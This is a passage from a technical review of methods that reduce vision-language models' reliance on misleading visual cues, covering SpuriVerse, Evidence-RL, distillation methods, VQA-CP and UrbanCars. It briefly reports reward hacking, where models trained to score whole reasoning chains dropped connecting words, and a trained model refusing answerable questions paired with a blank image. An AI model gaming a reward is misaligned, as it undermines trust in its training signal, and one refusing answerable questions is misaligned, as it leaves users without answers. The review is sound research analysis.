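If a correct answer depends on the marked region no more than on the others, m is 0 and the answer gets half of its correctness score. If it clearly depends on the marked region, it gets nearly the full score. In one example, two answers gave the correct count of four wheels. The one based on the usual number of wheels scored 0.11, and the one based on the wheels in the picture scored 0.78.

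This depends on marking the right region. The researchers marked regions with COCO's existing object boxes and trained on 15,314 questions about the attributes, number and position of objects, where the box will often contain the evidence. In 64% of cases, hiding the marked region from a frozen model lowered the answer's probability more than hiding random regions did. When the researchers marked a random object instead, the rate was 49%, about the same as chance.

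In the sunny umbrella scene, the reward could teach the shortcut because COCO's object boxes mark umbrellas but not the sky. Hiding the umbrella would make "sunny" more probable, so m could fall close to −1 and the right answer would earn about −0.1. "Rainy" would depend strongly on the marked region and earn about +0.1. Using this method on weather questions would require someone to mark the sky.

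The researchers tested four models on nine benchmarks, five on visual evidence and four on general reasoning. The average gain was 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 5.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 1.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 11.3 for Qwen3.5-9B. No model lost accuracy on any benchmark.

The largest of these gains is the least reliable. More than half of it comes from HallusionBench and VLMsAreBlind, where the untrained Qwen3.5-9B supposedly scored 47.2% and 46.4%, over 20 points below the older Qwen3-VL-8B. Its VLMsAreBlind score is also identical to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's (46.44%), which may be a copying error. On the other seven benchmarks, the average gain was 6.4 points.

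To isolate the effect of the evidence term, the researchers also trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same data with a reward for correctness alone. That model averaged 61.2%, slightly below the untrained model, while the model trained with the full reward averaged 73.8%. The 12.6-point difference probably overstates the value of the evidence term, because the correctness-only model fell from 66.2% to 36.0% on MMMU, which suggests some other problem in that run.

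FREAK, one of the nine benchmarks, contains pictures that contradict expectations, such as a rolling pin with one handle. Training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on FREAK from 12.2% to 26.4%. SophiaVL-R1, another reinforcement learning method that starts from the same model, reached 24.2% by rewarding the quality of the reasoning, without testing any region. None of the nine benchmarks compares accuracy with and without a misleading cue.

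The reported side effects are small. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.27 points on eight text-only benchmarks. The trained model also refused to answer some science questions paired with a blank image. When asked for the mass of a cement truck, it replied that it could not tell from the image, whereas the untrained model correctly chose 20 tons. The researchers regard this as the intended behaviour, but a user would probably prefer the answer, since the question needs no picture.

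A variant that scored the whole chain of reasoning led to reward hacking. Models dropped connecting words, which raised their average score per token, until their reasoning on counting questions averaged only 3.6 tokens.

### Distilling the response to a changed picture

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In the on-policy form, the student generates an answer, the teacher assigns a probability to each token in it, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. The student can match the teacher's answers while relying on a different part of the image.

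*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* describes a method called Cross-World On-Policy Distillation, which trains on each original picture (A) together with an edited version that has a different right answer (B). The loss has two parts:

L = L_world + λ L_trans.

L_world measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on each picture and adds the two distances. L_trans compares how the two models respond to the edit. For each model, it takes Δ = log p_A − log p_B, the change in every next token's log-probability between the pictures, and converts these changes into a probability distribution. It then measures the distance from the student's distribution to the teacher's.

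Suppose picture A shows an umbrella in the sun and picture B shows the same umbrella in the rain. The student's score for "sunny" minus its score for "rainy" is +0.5 on A and −0.5 on B, a shift of 1. The same difference for the teacher is +3 on A and −2 on B, a shift of 5. The transition loss pushes the student's shift toward 5. If a bias toward "rainy" lowered both of the teacher's differences by 1, its shift would still be 5, so the student would not learn that bias from the transition loss.

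The researchers tested this property by adding noise to the teacher's scores. The strongest noise, applied equally to both pictures, reduced the share of pairs on which the student answered correctly for both pictures by 12 points without the transition loss and by 2 points with it. When the noise had opposite signs on the two pictures, the drop was larger with the transition loss (about 11 points) than without it (about 3 points).

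The student model, Qwen3.5-4B, was trained on 2,365 pairs and tested on 594 others. In the main experiment, the teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that also received a short hint about the answer.

| Training | Right on both pictures of a pair | Average of seven standard benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 77.3% |
| Original pictures only | 60.6% | 79.8% |
| Both pictures, no transition loss | 59.1% | 79.4% |
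| Both pictures, with transition loss | 65.8% | 81.0% |

Training with a hinted teacher on the original pictures alone produced most of the gain. Adding the edited pictures helped only when the researchers also added the transition loss, which raised the score by 6.7 points, or about 40 of the 594 pairs.

The score for pairs is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because most of the improvement can be explained by higher accuracy on single pictures, especially the originals. The fully trained model was right on 78.1% of the original pictures and 82.8% of the edited ones. If success on one picture were unrelated to success on the other, it would be right on both in 64.7% of pairs, close to the actual 65.8%.

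The test pairs also came from the same editing process as the training pairs, and the researchers did not set aside any type of edit for testing. Every edited picture was 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and had a different answer from the original, so the student could have learned to recognise edited pictures. As a partial check, the researchers asked about parts of the scene that the edit had not changed. The trained student scored 73.6% on these questions and the untrained one 59.9%.

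The choice of teacher matters too. With the larger Qwen3.5-9B as the teacher, the student got only 55.4% of pairs right. Its average on the standard benchmarks still rose to 80.4%, but its score on HallusionBench fell from 70.4% to 68.7%.

*VC-OPD* (Feng, 2026) instead uses the altered picture to weight the tokens of the student's answer. The teacher scores each token twice, once with the original picture and once with 60% of the image patches removed. If a token becomes much less probable without those patches, it depends on the picture, and training gives it more weight. Stock phrases such as "let us consider" lose little probability and get less weight. The teacher's scores on the original picture still determine whether a token should become more or less likely, so the altered picture changes only the size of each update.

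With Qwen2.5-VL-7B as teacher and the 3B version as student, this method raised the student's average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 40.8% to 48.9%, compared with 46.6% for plain on-policy distillation. The full method also includes some initial training on the teacher's answers. The weighting itself added 1.1 to 1.5 points, depending on whether that initial training was included. Each training step took about 20% longer, but the student reached a given accuracy on geometry problems sooner.

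Feng's benchmarks cover mathematics, logic, counting and general knowledge, and do not isolate misleading cues. The weighting would probably do little to reduce a model's reliance on such cues. If a model says "rainy" because of an umbrella, removing most of the picture makes "rainy" less probable, so the token counts as dependent on the image. The method measures whether a token depends on the picture or on language, but not whether it depends on the sky or the umbrella. If the teacher made the same mistake, training would also pass it on with extra weight.

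### What comparisons of image classifiers suggest

These methods use different starting models, data and tests, so their results cannot be ranked against each other. For image classifiers, however, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five correction methods under the same conditions, with little training data and a very strong link between cue and label.

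Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved performance on new data most consistently. It looks for small changes to pictures that would flip the classifier's decision, then adds the changed pictures to the training data. Methods that first identify which features a classifier uses generally did better than the others, including Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training. Two details may have favoured this outcome. Bender also led the 2023 paper that introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation, and the study applied worst-group training to classifiers that had already learned the shortcut, although researchers normally use it from the start.

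The study also found practical obstacles that probably apply to vision-language models. Every method except counterfactual knowledge distillation needed labels showing which pictures contained the cue, and an automatic labelling tool worked poorly on complex features and very small groups. Validation sets contained too few pictures that contradicted the cue to be reliable for choosing settings or model versions. Yang and colleagues' validation sets had only about 12 types of cue, so their choice of model version may have had the same problem.

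PURGE also tests its method on a classifier, a version of CLIP, using Waterbirds. With this method, the classifier scored 79.6% on its worst group, compared with 73.7% for worst-group training and 77.1% for ordinary fine-tuning on pictures the researchers selected. The untrained classifier scored 44.9%, so much of the improvement may have come from the choice of data rather than the unlearning objective.

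### Training on both sides of a pair

Most of these methods use some kind of contrasting picture, but few train the model to answer correctly on both.

| Method | Contrasting pictures | How training uses them |
|---|---|---|
| SpuriVerse fine-tuning | Scenes with and without the cue | Trains only on those with the cue |
| PURGE, sorted by cue | Object without cue, cue without object, in unrelated photographs | Raises "yes" on one set and lowers it on the other |
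| CF-VLM | Original and edited picture | Lowers the edited picture's match with the original caption |
| Evidence-RL | Original and a version with a region hidden | Uses the hidden version only to set the reward |
| Cross-World On-Policy Distillation | Original and edited picture with different right answers | Trains the answers to both |
| VC-OPD | Original and a version with most patches removed | Uses the altered version only to weight tokens |

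A model trained on only one picture from each counterfactual pair can still learn a shortcut. If it sees umbrellas only in sunshine, it can learn to answer "sunny" whenever there is an umbrella. If it also sees the same umbrella in the rain, with "rainy" as the right answer, that rule fails on half of the pictures. The umbrella is in both, so only the weather can explain why the answers differ. Only Cross-World On-Policy Distillation trains the answers to both pictures, though its targets come from a teacher model that may be wrong.

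Training on pairs like this can make the model respond more strongly to the sky without reducing the umbrella's effect on its answer. The umbrella adds the same amount to the model's score for "rainy" in both pictures, and the transition loss cancels anything the two have in common. To reduce the umbrella's effect, the model also needs pairs in which the umbrella appears or disappears while the weather and the right answer stay the same. Sun and rain, each with and without an umbrella, would supply both kinds of pair, but none of these methods deliberately trains on all four scenes with the right answer to each.

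## Checking whether training removed the shortcut or replaced it

The two models that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on cue-present images answered nearly 80% of the unseen anchors correctly. They could have reached that score by using the sky instead of the umbrella, or by learning a new rule that happens to work on SpuriVerse. Similar doubts arose in earlier research on visual question answering, where some successful methods turned out to work for reasons their inventors had not intended.

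### Two explanations for the same gain

Yang and colleagues think the models learned to rely more on the overall scene. If so, a fine-tuned model shown a picture of an umbrella in sunshine gives the sky appropriate weight.

But every picture in the training set also comes with a tempting wrong option. A model could do well in training by learning that the option that first seems likely is wrong. This rule requires no knowledge of umbrellas or ski poles, so it would work for any new cue as long as the question had a tempting wrong option, and all of SpuriVerse's test questions do. Higher scores on unseen cues therefore fit both readings. The two differ on other pictures. Suppose the question is what the weather is like:

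| Picture | If the model attends to the whole scene | If it rejects the tempting answer |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella in sunshine | Right more often | Right more often |
| Umbrella in rain | As good as before | Right less often |
| Sunshine without an umbrella | As good as before | Right less often |

Most ordinary questions resemble the last two rows, because the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions should therefore fall little or not at all under the first reading, and a lot under the second. It fell by 14.0 points for Qwen and 16.6 for Llama, which is hard to reconcile with the simple form of the first reading.

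The simple form of the second reading, that the models learned to reject their original choice every time, fails too. Before training, Qwen got 35.2% of the test anchors right, so this rule would have given it at most 64.8%, even if it always found the right answer among the remaining options. After training, it scored 78.4%. Llama scored 80.0%, against a ceiling of 58.4%. On ordinary questions, the same rule would have limited Qwen to 18.8%, but it scored 67.2%. So the models must have learned something more selective.

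The models may have learned to discount whichever option is associated with the most prominent thing in the picture, unless other evidence for that option is strong. That would be partial progress toward attending to the whole scene, but it would still cause errors when the prominent thing is the answer. Alternatively, the models may have developed a stronger preference for option B, which is the right answer to most SpuriVerse questions. That preference could explain part of both the gain and the loss.

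Yang and colleagues report only the total for ordinary questions that the models began to get wrong, not which questions these were. Errors on pictures of umbrellas with no sky in view would suggest that the models had stopped using cues even when nothing better was available, while errors on pictures with plainly visible rain would suggest that they had learned to avoid obvious answers.

### Whether narrow training did general damage

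The loss may also be unrelated to cues. Fine-tuning on a small, uniform set of examples can weaken abilities that those examples do not require, and the cue-present set repeats about 87 questions many times.

The control with ordinary questions counts against the broadest version of this explanation, because the same amount of training on those barely lowered accuracy.

However, the control contained about 868 different questions, so it does not test the effect of repeating a few questions. Its training and test questions also came from the same four benchmarks. If training had weakened a skill that those benchmarks require, it would also have exercised that skill again. The test questions might not reveal damage to a skill outside the benchmarks, such as reading a chart.

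Llama also lost 7.0 points after training on the anchors, which are photographs that each appeared at most ten times in training. A loss can therefore occur without Stable Diffusion's style or a hundred repetitions of each question. General damage could explain part of the loss, but on its own it would also have lowered accuracy on the misleading questions, where both models improved greatly.

The experiment did not include a closer control that trained on the cue-free images. Such a control would help to separate these effects. If accuracy on ordinary questions again fell by 14 points, the narrow training set would be the likely cause. If it fell much less, that would suggest the cue caused most of the original drop.

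### How common misleading pictures would have to be

Whatever the cause of the loss, a user might accept it if misleading pictures were common enough. Suppose a share p of a user's questions resemble the anchors and the rest resemble the ordinary questions. Training then changes overall accuracy by p × gain − (1 − p) × loss. The two effects cancel when

p = loss / (gain + loss).

Yang and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their fine-tuning scores supply the numbers. Gains and losses are in percentage points.

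| Training set | Model | Gain on anchors | Loss on ordinary questions | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-present images | Qwen | 43.2 | 14.0 | 24% |
| Cue-present images | Llama | 38.4 | 16.6 | 30% |
| Mix | Qwen | 29.6 | 6.7 | 19% |
| Mix | Llama | 29.6 | 8.7 | 23% |

Training with the mix improves Qwen's overall accuracy only if more than about one question in five is misleading. The annotators confirmed 194 misleading ones among 55,911 benchmark questions, or 0.35%.

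That is an undercount, because the annotators saw only the errors that GPT-4o passed on to them. But even if a misleading cue had caused every one of GPT-4o's errors, the share would be 20.1%, which is below three of the four break-even points and barely above the lowest.

Yang and colleagues drew the ordinary questions at random, so the sample includes misleading questions at roughly their natural rate. Accuracy on this sample fell, so the training does more harm than good for users whose questions resemble the benchmarks.

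The training could still be worthwhile where misleading pictures are much more common or the errors they cause are more serious. If an error on a misleading question counted ten times as much as an ordinary error, the break-even share after training on cue-present images would fall to about 3% for Qwen and 4% for Llama.

### A test set whose construction gave away the answers

In the 2010s, visual question answering models had a similar problem with words. They tended to answer "2" to any question that began "how many" and "white" to questions about colour. Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test questions hid this, because the same answers were common in both.

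In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) rearranged the VQA v2 dataset to make VQA-CP, short for "changing priors". They grouped questions by their opening words and their answer, then put each group into either the training set or the test set. For example, questions that began "what color is the" and had the answer "white" might go into the training set, while those with the same opening and the answer "black" went into the test set. Both sets had the same kind of pictures, so a model that relied on the pictures should have handled the change.

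Every model tested was much less accurate on the new arrangement than on the original. The winner of the 2016 VQA Challenge fell from 59.7% to 36.3% overall, and from 77.9% to 41.0% on yes-or-no questions, where random guessing would score about 50%. A model that never received the picture fell from 43.0% to 16.0% overall.

Over the next two years, other researchers published methods that scored much higher on VQA-CP. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found that most of these methods exploited how the test set was made. Because of the grouping, answers that were common in training for a given kind of question were rare in the test, and vice versa, so a method could score well by favoring answers that were rare in training.

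To demonstrate this, they built deliberately useless systems. One read only the first words of the question and guessed at random, favouring answers that had been rare in training. It scored 83.3% on yes-or-no questions, while the best of nine published methods scored 72.8%.

Another system took an ordinary trained model and discarded its highest-scoring answer. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 43.0% to 82.4%, but on held-out questions with the same answer frequencies as the training set, accuracy over all question types fell from 64.7% to 30.9%. This result is the closest precedent for the idea that SpuriVerse training teaches models to reject the tempting answer. However, the 34-point loss on familiar questions was much larger than the SpuriVerse models' losses of 14 and 17 points.

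On VQA-CP, the popular answer was right in training and wrong in the test, so a method would reject it only if someone who knew about the test set had designed it to. On SpuriVerse, the tempting answer is wrong in both, so a model can learn to reject it from the training examples alone, even if nobody intended it to.

Teney and colleagues also criticised how researchers checked for side effects. VQA-CP had no official validation set, so most researchers chose settings using test scores. To measure performance on familiar questions, they trained a second copy of the model on VQA v2, which has more evenly balanced answers, and reported that copy's score. In one demonstration, a simple method raised the VQA-CP test score from 38.8% to 55.4%, above all nine published methods. The same model lost 10.5 points on held-out questions from its own training distribution, but the copy retrained on VQA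 v2 lost only 2.7.

Yang and colleagues avoided both mistakes. They chose model versions with a separate validation set, and they found the loss on ordinary questions only because they tested the same fine-tuned model on both misleading and ordinary questions.

### Hints that worked when they were wrong

Another group of methods tried to make models use the right part of the picture. Two of them, HINT and SCR, trained models to rely more on regions that people had marked as important to the question. Both raised accuracy on VQA-CP by 8 to 9 points.

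Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with bad hints. In one version, they reversed the importance scores of the image regions, so the models learned to depend on irrelevant regions. In another, they assigned the scores at random. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the VQA-CP test.

| Hints used in training | HINT | SCR |
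|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Regions that people had marked | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |

The improvement therefore did not depend on the model attending to the relevant part of the image. Shrestha and colleagues noticed that accuracy on the training set had fallen from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and 75.9% with SCR. They concluded that the extra training objective had made the models fit the training answers less closely, so that they lost some of what they had learned about which answers were common. To test this, they replaced the hints with a term that pushed the score of every possible answer toward zero. Applying this term to 1% of the training data gave a test accuracy of 48.9%.

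Even with good hints, the image region that most influenced the answer was among the three most relevant regions for only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. These shares were higher than with bad hints, so the good hints had some effect on how the models used the picture, but that effect did not improve the test score.

A later paper, *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024), argues that bad data had hidden the value of such methods. In many training and test questions, the model's input lacked the visual information needed to answer, so no hint could have helped. The usual way of matching regions to questions also marked too many objects, an average of 5.4 per question on the GQA dataset, compared with 2.6 when matching by meaning. If this is right, grounding a model in the relevant region may work better than the 2020 results suggest. But the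 experiment with wrong hints shows that a higher score on VQA-CP was poor evidence of grounding.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

A method that reduces a model's dependence on one cue may increase its dependence on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* using UrbanCars, a dataset they assembled in which a classifier must tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, 95% of the cars of each type appear on a matching background, such as an alley for city cars or a forest road for country cars, and 95% appear beside a matching object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

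The table shows how many percentage points a classifier's accuracy drops from its normal level when one or both cues suggest the wrong type of car. "Balanced" training uses cue labels to select a training subset in which the cue no longer predicts the type of car.

| Training | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Balanced for background | none | 36.4 | 35.8 |
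| Balanced for object | 60.2 | none | 62.4 |
| Balanced for both | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |

Balancing one cue removed the dependence on it but made the other cue's effect three to four times as large. Someone who tested only the background would have concluded the problem was solved. Balancing both cues avoided this, but normal accuracy fell from 97.6% to 71.1%, perhaps because little training data remained.

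The same thing happened with cues that nobody had planted. Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet associate watermarks with cardboard boxes, because many of the training photographs of boxes carry one. Adding a watermark raised their standard classifier's accuracy on boxes by 30 points, and by 36 points after training intended to reduce its reliance on texture.

They also proposed training a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, and another classifier to decide how much weight each layer gets. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points, with normal accuracy at 96.7%. This method requires knowing the kinds of shortcut in advance, which is rarely possible for a model trained on web data.

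Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a mathematical account of why this happens. In a simplified linear classifier, the core feature and each cue have a strength s, and the classifier answers correctly if

s_core + (strengths of cues that agree with the right answer) − (strengths of cues that disagree) > 0.

Training on edited pictures in which a cue varies at random removes that cue from the sum. In a made-up example, the car itself has a strength of 1, the background 2 and the object 2.

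| Picture | Before | After removing the background cue |
|---|---|---|
| Only background misleads | 1 − 2 + 2 = 1, right | 1 + 2 = 3, right |
| Only object misleads | 1 + 2 − 2 = 1, right | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong |
| Both mislead | 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, wrong | 1 − 2 = −1, wrong |

In the second row, the background had been cancelling out the misleading object, so once the classifier stops using the background, the object determines the answer. The worst case still improves, from −3 to −1, and Alavi proves that in this model removing another cue never lowers accuracy on the worst group.

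Experiments on bird photographs with both a misleading background and a misleading watermark followed the same pattern. Training against the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark misled, while accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4%. Training against both cues raised it to 98.2%.

Mistakes in the edited pictures can undo much of this gain. When 5% of the edits replaced the bird with one of the other class but kept the old label, worst-group accuracy after training against only the background shortcut fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Checking training images by hand, as was done for SpuriVerse, is therefore worthwhile.

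Another of Alavi's experiments seems to contradict SpuriVerse. A network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with eight planted cues, and the training removed four of them. On pictures where only the other four cues were misleading, accuracy fell by 42.4 points. So training against some cues made the network more vulnerable to the rest, whereas Yang and colleagues' models became much better at resisting cues they had not trained on.

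The models may explain the difference. Alavi's network was trained from scratch and had little else to use, since the animal alone allowed only about 73% accuracy. A large pretrained model can already recognise sunlight, so it may only need to give that evidence more weight.

The training data also differ. In Alavi's edited pictures, a treated cue agrees with the right answer half the time, so it gives the classifier no information. In SpuriVerse's training pictures, the answer that goes with the cue is always wrong. Training therefore rewards a model for rejecting such answers, and the model could learn to do the same with cues it has not seen. This explanation favours the rival reading, but no experiment has yet distinguished it from the first.

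The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that such tests can confirm that a model avoids a known shortcut, but not that it now uses features relevant to the task. The survey also says it is unclear how to handle shortcuts when a model is pretrained on a large general dataset and then fine-tuned on a small one, as in SpuriVerse training.

### Mixed results from counterfactual text

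Language researchers tried counterfactual training before it became common for images. They asked people to change a sentence slightly so that its correct label changed, then trained models on both versions. In one common task, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first. If the first sentence describes two children eating pizza, "the two children are eating something" follows, but "the two children are drinking something" contradicts the first sentence.

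An early study, *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), reports that adding edited examples helped no more than adding a similar number of ordinary ones. The edited examples sometimes made models less robust on difficult cases.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, trace the problem to a lack of variety in the edits. If people always change the verb, a model can learn to look only at verbs and miss a change from "two children" to "three children". The number of children is real evidence, but it stays the same within each edited pair, so in training it looks as irrelevant as a spurious feature. In a simplified linear model, they show that edits do more harm than good if they alter less than about 77% of the real evidence, measured by its squared strength.

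They then sorted real edits by type and trained a language model on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples. The table shows accuracy on three types of edit.

| Training examples | Words inserted | Words replaced | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unedited | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Words inserted | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Words replaced | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |

Each kind of training improved performance on its own type of edit and worsened it on the other two. But on a different task, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, training on replaced words raised accuracy from 61.0% to 70.8% on edits that changed a number word.

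Joshi and He also increased the number of edit types while keeping the training set the same size, and accuracy on a different dataset rose. SpuriVerse lacks this comparison, but the result makes it more plausible that variety of cues matters for images too. However, the edited text also strengthened two shortcuts already in the data. One was to assume that a sentence follows from another if it repeats many of its words, and the other was to treat negation as a sign of contradiction.

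Later, *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) had more success using software that rewrites film reviews more extensively than a minimal edit would. Training on these rewrites beat training on human edits in most tests on new kinds of data. Training on human edits still worked better when the test was also made of human edits, and the paper suggests this may be because the training and test data were similar. SpuriVerse's generated test pictures have the same weakness of resembling the training data, but its anchors do not, because they are photographs.

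In *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023), adding 20,892 automatically generated picture-caption examples to training improved models' ability to match pictures and captions, both on new datasets and on ordinary COCO photographs. Earlier work with text had often found that counterfactual training lowered performance on familiar data, but this result shows that it does not have to, at least on this simpler task.

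### Tests that would separate the explanations

Five tests would together distinguish a model that uses the right evidence from one that has learned a new shortcut.

1. **Pictures where the cue is right.** A model that has learned to reject tempting answers should do worse on an umbrella in the rain. One that attends to the whole scene should not.
2. **Pictures without the cue.** Comparing accuracy with and without the umbrella, before and after training, shows whether its influence has shrunk or the model has simply become better at the task.
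3. **Cues from another source and another generator.** These should include questions that nobody selected because a model had failed them. Otherwise a model can profit from the selection rule, as methods did on VQA-CP.
4. **Open-ended answers.** Without a list of options, there is no tempting one to reject. If the gain disappears when the model answers in its own words, it probably depended on the format.
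5. **General benchmarks.** Tests of unrelated skills, such as reading charts or solving problems without a picture, would reveal general damage.

Shuffling the answer options in all of these tests would also show whether a model favors one letter. Two studies trained models directly against misleading cues, and the table shows which tests each study ran on its fine-tuned models. PURGE is the unlearning method from *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*.

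| Test | SpuriVerse fine-tuning | PURGE |
|---|---|---|
| Cue is right | Not separately | Yes |
| No cue | No | Yes |
| Other source or generator | Partly: photographs, but from the same benchmarks and selection rule | Yes, but without separating new cues from familiar ones |
| Open-ended answers | No | Yes, captions |
| General benchmarks | Only ordinary questions from the same benchmarks | No |

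PURGE's results on Causal-HalBench show why the second test matters. This benchmark replaces one object in a photograph and asks about another that remains. The replacement raised LLaVA's error rate on the remaining object from 19.8% to 24.3% before training, and from 8.7% to 10.4% afterwards. The increase shrank from 4.5 points to 1.7, but this does not by itself show that LLaVA depended less on context, because it also made far fewer errors on the original photographs after training. In relative terms, the replacement increased the error rate by about a fifth both times.

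The pattern was similar for Qwen3.5, but for Qwen3-VL the relative increase fell from 19% to 8%. So for two of the three models, training made errors rarer without clearly changing how much the context contributed to them. PURGE includes no general benchmark, so its low count of new errors doesn't rule out general damage either.

By contrast, the papers on reinforcement learning and distillation methods (Evidence-RL, Cross-World On-Policy Distillation and VC-OPD) all report results on several general benchmarks, but none compares accuracy with and without a misleading cue. Li et al. and Alavi could test every combination of cue and label because they assembled the pictures themselves, but they tested image classifiers rather than models that answer questions.

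SpuriVerse's makers generated ten cue-free pictures for every anchor, so the second test needs no new images. The first test needs scenes in which the cue's usual answer is correct, such as umbrellas in the rain. Generating ten for each of the 124 anchors would cost about $99 at the price Yang and colleagues paid, and someone would have to check all 1,240 pictures by hand.
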